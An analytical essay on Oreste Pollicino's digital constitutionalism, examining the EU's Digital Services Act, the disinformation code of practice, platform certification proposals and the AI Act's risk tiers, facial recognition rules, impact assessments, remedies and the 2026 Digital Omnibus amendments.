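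The department objects on legal grounds to Brussels making an American company give reasons and hear complaints. Someone can value both practices and still share that objection. In terms of Pollicino's quadrangle, this dispute is about space, and replacing values with procedure does not resolve it.

Companies have been more accommodating of the DSA than the US government has. Meta changed its complaint system while the government was attacking the law. Peers counts nearly half of the companies under the DSA's strictest rules as non-American. Companies probably comply because they want to keep their European users. The EU's procedural rules have reached American companies through the market, much as the GDPR did, but there is little sign so far of the constitutional agreement that Pollicino hoped for.

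### Disinformation

Disinformation is hard for any platform law to address because much of it is lawful. In 2018 the Commission left the problem largely to platforms and advertisers, who wrote a voluntary code of practice. De Gregorio and Pollicino (2025), in *The European Constitutional Way to Address Disinformation*, call the result disappointing because the promises were vague and outsiders could hardly check them. They blame the Commission's faith in the American metaphor of a marketplace of ideas.

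A stronger code followed in June 2022, with 34 initial signatories, including Google, Meta, Twitter, TikTok, fact-checkers and campaign groups. They promised, among other things, to cut off advertising income from disinformation, act against fake accounts and report on their progress using set indicators.

Pollicino acted as "honest broker" in the drafting of the code. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the code names him and the consultancy Valdani, Vicari and Associates, and states that the signatories contracted the drafting support, so they presumably paid for it. His journal, MediaLaws, reported that De Gregorio also helped facilitate the drafting. Their article declares no competing interests, but the two men are judging a code they helped produce, which makes outside criticism more valuable even if their account is right.

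Some of that criticism came from EU DisinfoLab (2022), an organisation that studies disinformation. It welcomed the code but declined to sign, chiefly because it lacked the resources. It also objected to the non-disclosure agreements required of signatories, which might have restricted its public criticism. It warned that letting signatories choose their own commitments would leave "gaping holes". It also said that the code let people appeal only against excessive removal, whereas the DSA also lets them challenge a platform's failure to act. Several civil society groups had also complained about how the process involved outside experts.

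The code gained legal weight on 1 July 2025, when it became a code of conduct under the DSA. The European Commission explains that full adherence may now count as an appropriate way for the largest platforms to reduce risk, and that the annual audit covers their commitments. The code remains voluntary, but the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join when judging whether a platform has broken the law. The *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* website lists 42 signatories. X, which had signed as Twitter, is the main big platform missing, according to Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* of the DSA.

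De Gregorio and Pollicino see the code as the "soft" half of a European model and binding laws such as the DSA as the "hard" half. Another such law, the European Media Freedom Act, requires the largest platforms to give a media outlet their reasons and normally 24 hours to respond before suspending its content for breaking their terms. The two scholars place the model between leaving disinformation to the market and making it a crime. The model targets how false content spreads because the EU has little power to decide what people may say and public authorities often lack the platforms' data and expertise.

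They think AI makes this more urgent, because anyone can now produce convincing fakes and tailor political messages to particular groups. One of their examples is a fabricated recording of London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, seeming to call for postponing Armistice Day events. Automated moderation is an uncertain defence. When Google and Meta relied on it more heavily early in the pandemic, it wrongly suspended accounts and posts while false health information continued to spread.

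The distinction between content and its spread works well for networks of fake accounts, which a platform can detect from their behaviour. It works less well for a false claim about a vaccine that real people share. Before a platform can show that claim to fewer users, somebody has to decide that it is false, and under this model that is usually the platform or a fact-checker. De Gregorio and Pollicino acknowledge that vague duties to reduce risk can give companies regulatory power, and that close cooperation can let companies capture the regulator. They propose involving more groups and strengthening accountability, but the complaints of 2022 show how difficult that was even while the code was being written.

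### Certifying platforms

By 2025 Pollicino had become more doubtful about legislation. In the policy brief *Certification of Business Practices and Algorithms of Digital Platforms* (2025), he, the management scholar Dovev Lavie and the economist Tommaso Valletti describe the DSA and the Digital Markets Act as ambiguous and complex, with loopholes and inconsistencies. They add that regulation often favours large companies, which can more easily afford to comply, and propose voluntary certification to supplement regulation.

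An independent organisation would score each platform against published standards. Its inspectors would interview managers and programmers, read the code and test the algorithms, because a company can misdescribe its practices more easily than disguise its code. They would publish the results so users could compare platforms. The model is ISO 9001, a quality standard that firms first adopted to stand out and now often need to compete.

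Lavie and colleagues do not expect the dominant companies to seek certification voluntarily. They hope smaller services such as Signal and Mastodon will win users with their certificates and put pressure on the rest. If that fails, regulators could require dominant platforms to get certified. They present the scheme as a middle ground between Europe and the United States, since it relies on market incentives.

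The proposal's main weakness is its reliance on users, who join a social network largely because their friends are there. Their friends won't move to another platform just because it has a good score. Making certification compulsory would turn it back into regulation and partly duplicate the audits that the DSA already requires. The proposal would add most for smaller platforms and for harmful practices that no law forbids.

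### Terzis's objection

Petros Terzis, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, thinks that rules of this kind start too late. In *Against digital constitutionalism* (2024), he argues that the movement treats users as citizens of a digital order, while the companies treat them as a source of data and labour. The public may debate how a platform should moderate posts, but it never got to decide whether advertising should fund social media. Companies make those choices when they design their products, and constitutional language may make the results look legitimate. To change them, the public would need a "seat at the product design table".

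Terzis also denies that companies became powerful because law was absent. For example, the European Commission allowed Google to buy the advertising firm DoubleClick in 2008. This part of the objection applies less to Pollicino, who traces private power partly to Section 230 and the E-Commerce Directive. But Pollicino mostly regards those laws as too permissive, whereas Terzis thinks that law actively builds corporate power and that the DSA continues to do so by letting commercial value determine what people see.

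The right to complain about a removed post does not answer the main objection, because it leaves the product unchanged. The duties on systemic risk go further. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user, and Article 35 expressly covers the design of a service. In February 2026 the Commission used these risk duties to challenge TikTok's endless scrolling and automatic playback, which it provisionally found addictive. A regulator can therefore demand changes to a product, though usually after millions of people have begun to use it. Certification would involve inspectors more closely in development, but only at companies that choose to be certified.

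These measures give users and workers no vote on what a company builds, and they leave the advertising model lawful. Terzis has no ready alternative either. He concedes that a role in design is unrealistic because the companies will not allow it, and he does not propose a law that would force the companies to do so.

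## How does Pollicino assess the EU's AI Act?

Pollicino supports the AI Act but doubts that it gives people enough means to contest what AI systems do to them. In *Possiamo affermare che l’AI Act sia parte integrante del digital constitutionalism?*, Pollicino (2025) concludes that the Act is an integral part of digital constitutionalism. In his view it continues the work of the GDPR and the DSA, and with stronger remedies it could one day count as a true constitution for artificial intelligence.

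He develops this assessment in two 2026 articles. *The Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) and the EU's Digital Regulation* (Pollicino and Monti 2026) examines how the FRA influenced EU law. Matteo Monti, a researcher in comparative public law in Pisa, wrote the part on speech, and Pollicino wrote the part on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law* (Pollicino 2026), which Pollicino wrote alone, covers some of the same ground. Both draw on his 2025 work on AI autonomy with the legal scholar Federica Paolucci.

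### Digital constitutionalism 2.0

Pollicino and Monti call the law of online speech and platforms "digital constitutionalism 1.0" and the law of AI "2.0". Platform rules are based on the assumption that somebody can explain a decision, such as the removal of a photograph. Pollicino thinks AI weakens this assumption. A programmer wrote the criteria in older software, and a court could read them. A machine-learning system derives its criteria from data, so even its developers may be unable to explain why it rated one loan applicant below another.

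Pollicino uses "autonomy" to mean that a system can operate and adapt with little human intervention. As autonomy grows, human supervision tends to be reduced to auditing after the event, and it becomes harder to decide whether the developer or the user is responsible for an error. His point about opacity is stronger than the one about adaptation, since many commercial models stay the same until their developer releases an update.

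Pollicino separates two questions about the rule of law. Suppose a city uses AI to choose which benefit claims to investigate for fraud. One question is about how the city uses the system: whether a law permits it, whether claimants know about it, whether an official can overrule the system, and whether a wrongly accused family can get its money back in time. The other is about choices built into the system, such as which past cases it learned from and how high a score triggers an investigation. If the city lowers that score, it catches more fraud but also investigates more honest people. Pollicino considers setting the score a normative choice, even if an engineer makes it by changing one number.

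Courts have made some progress on the first question. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German agency calculated credit scores and lenders made the final decisions. The Court of Justice held that the scoring itself is an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender draws heavily on it. Pollicino concludes that safeguards should depend on a system's real effect, whether or not a human signs off on the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that people may demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. But judges usually examine the built-in choices only after someone has suffered harm and sued.

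This is why Pollicino objects to regulation by reaction. One of his examples is Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from billions of social media images before Italy's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022. Another is ChatGPT, which the same authority temporarily banned in March 2023 over its collection of personal data and its lack of age checks.

Pollicino says the ChatGPT ban directly influenced the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can serve many different tasks. The chronology supports only part of this claim. In December 2022, almost four months before the ban, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had already adopted a negotiating position that included duties for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament wrote its own version in June 2023, soon after the ban. The episode also shows how well reactive regulation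 can work, because one authority was able to use an older law to act within months of ChatGPT's release.

### Risk in place of a fixed balance of rights

The Act sorts AI by risk. The dates below include the July 2026 amendments, as set out in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* and the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

| Category | Examples | Main rules | Apply from |
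|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring; harmful manipulation; most live facial recognition by police in public places | A ban, in some cases with exceptions | 2 February 2025; two new bans, on AI for non-consensual intimate images and for child sexual abuse material, from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | AI for hiring, schools, credit, policing, migration and courts; safety components of regulated products | Risk management, good data, documentation and human oversight; a FRIA for certain users | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
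| Limited-risk systems | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure that people are dealing with AI; marking of synthetic content | 2 August 2026; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | Documentation and a copyright policy; for the most capable models, also evaluation and reduction of systemic risks | 2 August 2025, with more time for models already on the market |

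Most other AI, such as a spam filter, faces almost no specific duties.

Pollicino argues that the Act is designed this way because legislators could not settle in advance how to balance the rights involved. In the law of online speech, they could weigh a fairly stable set of interests, but the rights AI affects vary by setting, such as equality in a hiring tool, asylum in a border system and fair trial in a courtroom. The Act therefore makes companies and authorities assess the risk in each setting. In the 2025 essay, he calls risk "the new constitutional metric".

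He overstates the impossibility, because legislators did settle some conflicts themselves. Pollicino himself reads the bans as a defence of human dignity against efficiency and profit. In the 2026 amendments, legislators also decided in advance when equality may prevail over data protection, by giving developers a broader legal basis for processing sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias.

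Assessing risk is also an awkward substitute for protecting rights. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 allows a high-risk system onto the market if its remaining risk is "acceptable". The EU Charter instead requires any restriction of a right to have a basis in law, be necessary and proportionate, and leave the core of the right intact. A benefits system that wrongly accuses a few families in a million may have an acceptable error rate, but each of those families can still claim that the authority violated their rights.

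The Act also leaves it first to the company to decide what is acceptable. Pollicino criticised a similar arrangement in *Google Spain*. The Act adds documentation and supervision, but the people affected need not take part in the assessment.

### Police facial recognition

Pollicino gives the example of a national police force that wants to use facial recognition in airports and city centres to identify suspects in real time. He classifies the system as a prohibited practice under Article 5. The police may still use it in exceptional situations, such as terrorism, but must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) that covers privacy, liberty and the presumption of innocence.

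This outline is broadly consistent with Article 5 but needs some corrections. Pollicino attributes the ban to the use of biometric data and the possible effect on rights, but many permitted systems share those features. The ban applies to real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement. Detectives who run a face from last month's footage through a database are using a high-risk system, not a prohibited one.

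The exceptions are also narrower than his summary suggests. Police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may act against an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in crimes listed in Annex II, such as murder, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. In every case they may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting. Scanning everyone in a city centre to improve security, which is close to the aim in Pollicino's example, would not qualify.

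He leaves out two further safeguards. A member state must first pass a law that allows such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use, normally beforehand. In an emergency the police can start at once but must request approval within 24 hours. Judicial approval is probably a stronger protection than the FRIA, which the police write themselves, because a judge can refuse permission.

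Police who want to use the exceptions in Article 5 appear to need a FRIA already, because Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and makes the FRIA a condition of using them. But high-risk duties for law enforcement do not apply until December 2027, according to the National Law Review, and these include Article 27, which specifies what a FRIA contains.

### Which companies must carry out a FRIA

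Under Article 27, the organisation using the system must describe how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they might suffer. The organisation must also explain how people will supervise the system and how it will handle failures and complaints. It then notifies the supervisory authority of the results, but does not need the authority's approval.

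Pollicino finds this duty relatively clear for public authorities, because the EU Charter binds them directly. He sees a gap for private companies, since not all Charter rights have horizontal effect. His example is the right to liberty and security in Article 6, which people can invoke only against the state. A company might reasonably wonder how to assess its effect on such a right.

The wording of Article 27 leaves a simpler and larger gap. Among private companies, it requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) only from those that provide public services and those that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An ordinary employer that filters job applicants with a high-risk system does not have to carry out a FRIA, nor does a shopping centre that identifies visitors by their faces for its own purposes. The ban on police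 use of live facial recognition does not apply to the shopping centre either, so the main legal obstacle there is the GDPR.

Horizontal effect matters less than Pollicino suggests for the companies that Article 27 does cover, because the Act requires them to assess possible harm to people's rights whether or not the Charter binds them. It matters again once an assessment has revealed a serious danger. Article 27 does not forbid the company to go ahead, so anyone who wants to stop it needs a right enforceable against that company.

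### Did the FRA shape the Act?

Pollicino and Monti find five points on which the Act matches earlier work by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). The Act treats AI as a matter of fundamental rights, restricts biometric identification, imposes stricter duties on riskier systems, introduces the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) and requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The FRA warned about police facial recognition in 2019 and studied AI in public administration in 2020.

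Pollicino and Monti also have some direct evidence. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which accompanied its proposal for the Act, cites the FRA's 2020 report and names the agency among those who wanted stronger assessment of risks to rights, but Parliament's plenary debates hardly mention it. They conclude that the FRA "indirectly but substantively contributed" to the Act by defining the problem and the methods for dealing with it.

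The five matches do not establish influence, because others made similar proposals at about the same time or earlier. In April 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI called for human oversight and fundamental rights impact assessments. The Commission proposed a risk-based law in its white paper of February 2020, ten months before the FRA published its report on public administration.

Pollicino and Monti consider the fundamental rights impact assessment one of the clearest cases of influence by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), but it partly counts against their argument. The Commission knew the FRA's position in 2021 and still left the assessment out of its proposal. Parliament added the assessment in 2023. The FRA may have persuaded members of Parliament, but showing this would require evidence from the negotiations.

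Pollicino and Monti attribute the agency's low profile in the debates to its advisory role. This is plausible, but it makes their thesis hard to refute, since both a citation and the absence of one would fit it. They relied on documents rather than interviews and acknowledge that the FRA may also have had informal influence. Pollicino had sat on the agency's management board for much of the period, but the note on the authors mentions only his chair at Bocconi. The FRA's role is easier to document after the Act's adoption, when the agency helped the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, develop the template for FRIAs.

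### Remedies, and the harsher verdict of Smuha and Yeung

Pollicino's main criticism in the 2025 essay is that the Act contains too little about effective remedies. He thinks it is unclear whether people can go to court to challenge an automated decision that seriously affects them.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a supervisory authority. Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when a decision that relied on listed high-risk AI significantly affects them, though some kinds of listed AI are exempt. Neither article requires anyone to reverse the decision, so a rejected job applicant would still have to sue under discrimination or data protection law. The DSA's complaint procedure, by contrast, can lead to a reversal.

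In the 2026 article on the rule of law, Pollicino proposes that explanations should be understandable to people without technical training, and that courts and authorities should be able to order quick disclosure and interim relief. He also suggests that companies that build or use AI might have to prove that they acted properly, which would help claimants who cannot inspect the system. He leaves open whether the Act will achieve a "constitutional restoration" or become a compliance exercise that makes opaque systems look legitimate.

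Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung, two scholars of law and technology, are more sceptical in *The European Union's AI Act* (2025). They argue that the Act delegates critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress, and may deliver far less than it promises. Most providers of listed high-risk systems certify their own compliance. They can rely on technical standards written by private bodies, whose engineers have little experience deciding, for example, how much discrimination is tolerable.

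Pollicino sees the same delegation more favourably. He calls it co-regulation and counts it among the most innovative features of European digital constitutionalism, because the state needs the companies' knowledge but still makes the final decision. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether authorities can verify what companies tell them. The FRA's 2025 report on high-risk AI gives Smuha and Yeung some support. The agency found that organisations often lacked the methods and capacity to assess effects on rights, and that self-assessment works only with independent, well-funded oversight.

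The Act also does little about the example that opens Pollicino's 2026 article. In 2025, Italian newspaper publishers complained to the communications regulator about Google's AI summaries above search results, calling them a "traffic killer". Pollicino worries less about the publishers' revenue than about a private system that determines which sources and claims people encounter. Summarising or ranking news is not on the Act's high-risk list. Parliament had wanted to add the largest social media platforms' recommender systems, but the final text left them out. The DSA, the older platform law, fits the problem better than the AI Act, the law of "2.0", because it imposes duties on systemic risk.

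### The 2026 delay and Pollicino's press commentary

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for products. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, legislators delayed them because the technical standards and the bodies that certify products were not ready. This strengthens Smuha and Yeung's case, since legislators had to postpone public duties while private standard-setters finished their work.

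The amendments strengthened parts of the Act by adding the two new bans and giving the AI Office new enforcement powers, including daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The transparency duties took effect in August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt stresses. But companies and authorities now only have to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI, where they previously had to ensure it. The high-risk duties, which Pollicino calls the core of the Act, are still a year away. The FRA had advised against lowering protection in the name of simplification and thought practical guidance would be more useful at such an early stage.

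Pollicino and Paolucci criticised the Digital Omnibus simplification package soon after the Commission proposed it in November 2025. The title of their article on the website Agenda Digitale warns that Europe may lose itself through the package. A month earlier, in a column for *Il Sole 24 Ore*, Pollicino had described an EU torn between consolidating its regulatory power and competing globally.

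Pollicino does not think regulation is enough. In January 2025 he co-wrote a column supporting an AI counterpart to CERN, the European physics laboratory. An October 2025 newspaper column listed on his author page discusses a book on digital constitutionalism. It calls the Act "an imperfect solution" that marks a direction, and argues that Europe also needs a real presence in technology. In May 2026 he praised Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* for treating AI as more than a technical or regulatory matter.

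In September 2025, shortly before the final adoption of Italy's own AI law, Pollicino welcomed the law as a decisive step. The law names the National Cybersecurity Agency, which he advises, as one of the authorities that supervise AI. It left many details to the government. In October 2026, the government adopted Legislative Decree 179 to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, as Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* describes.
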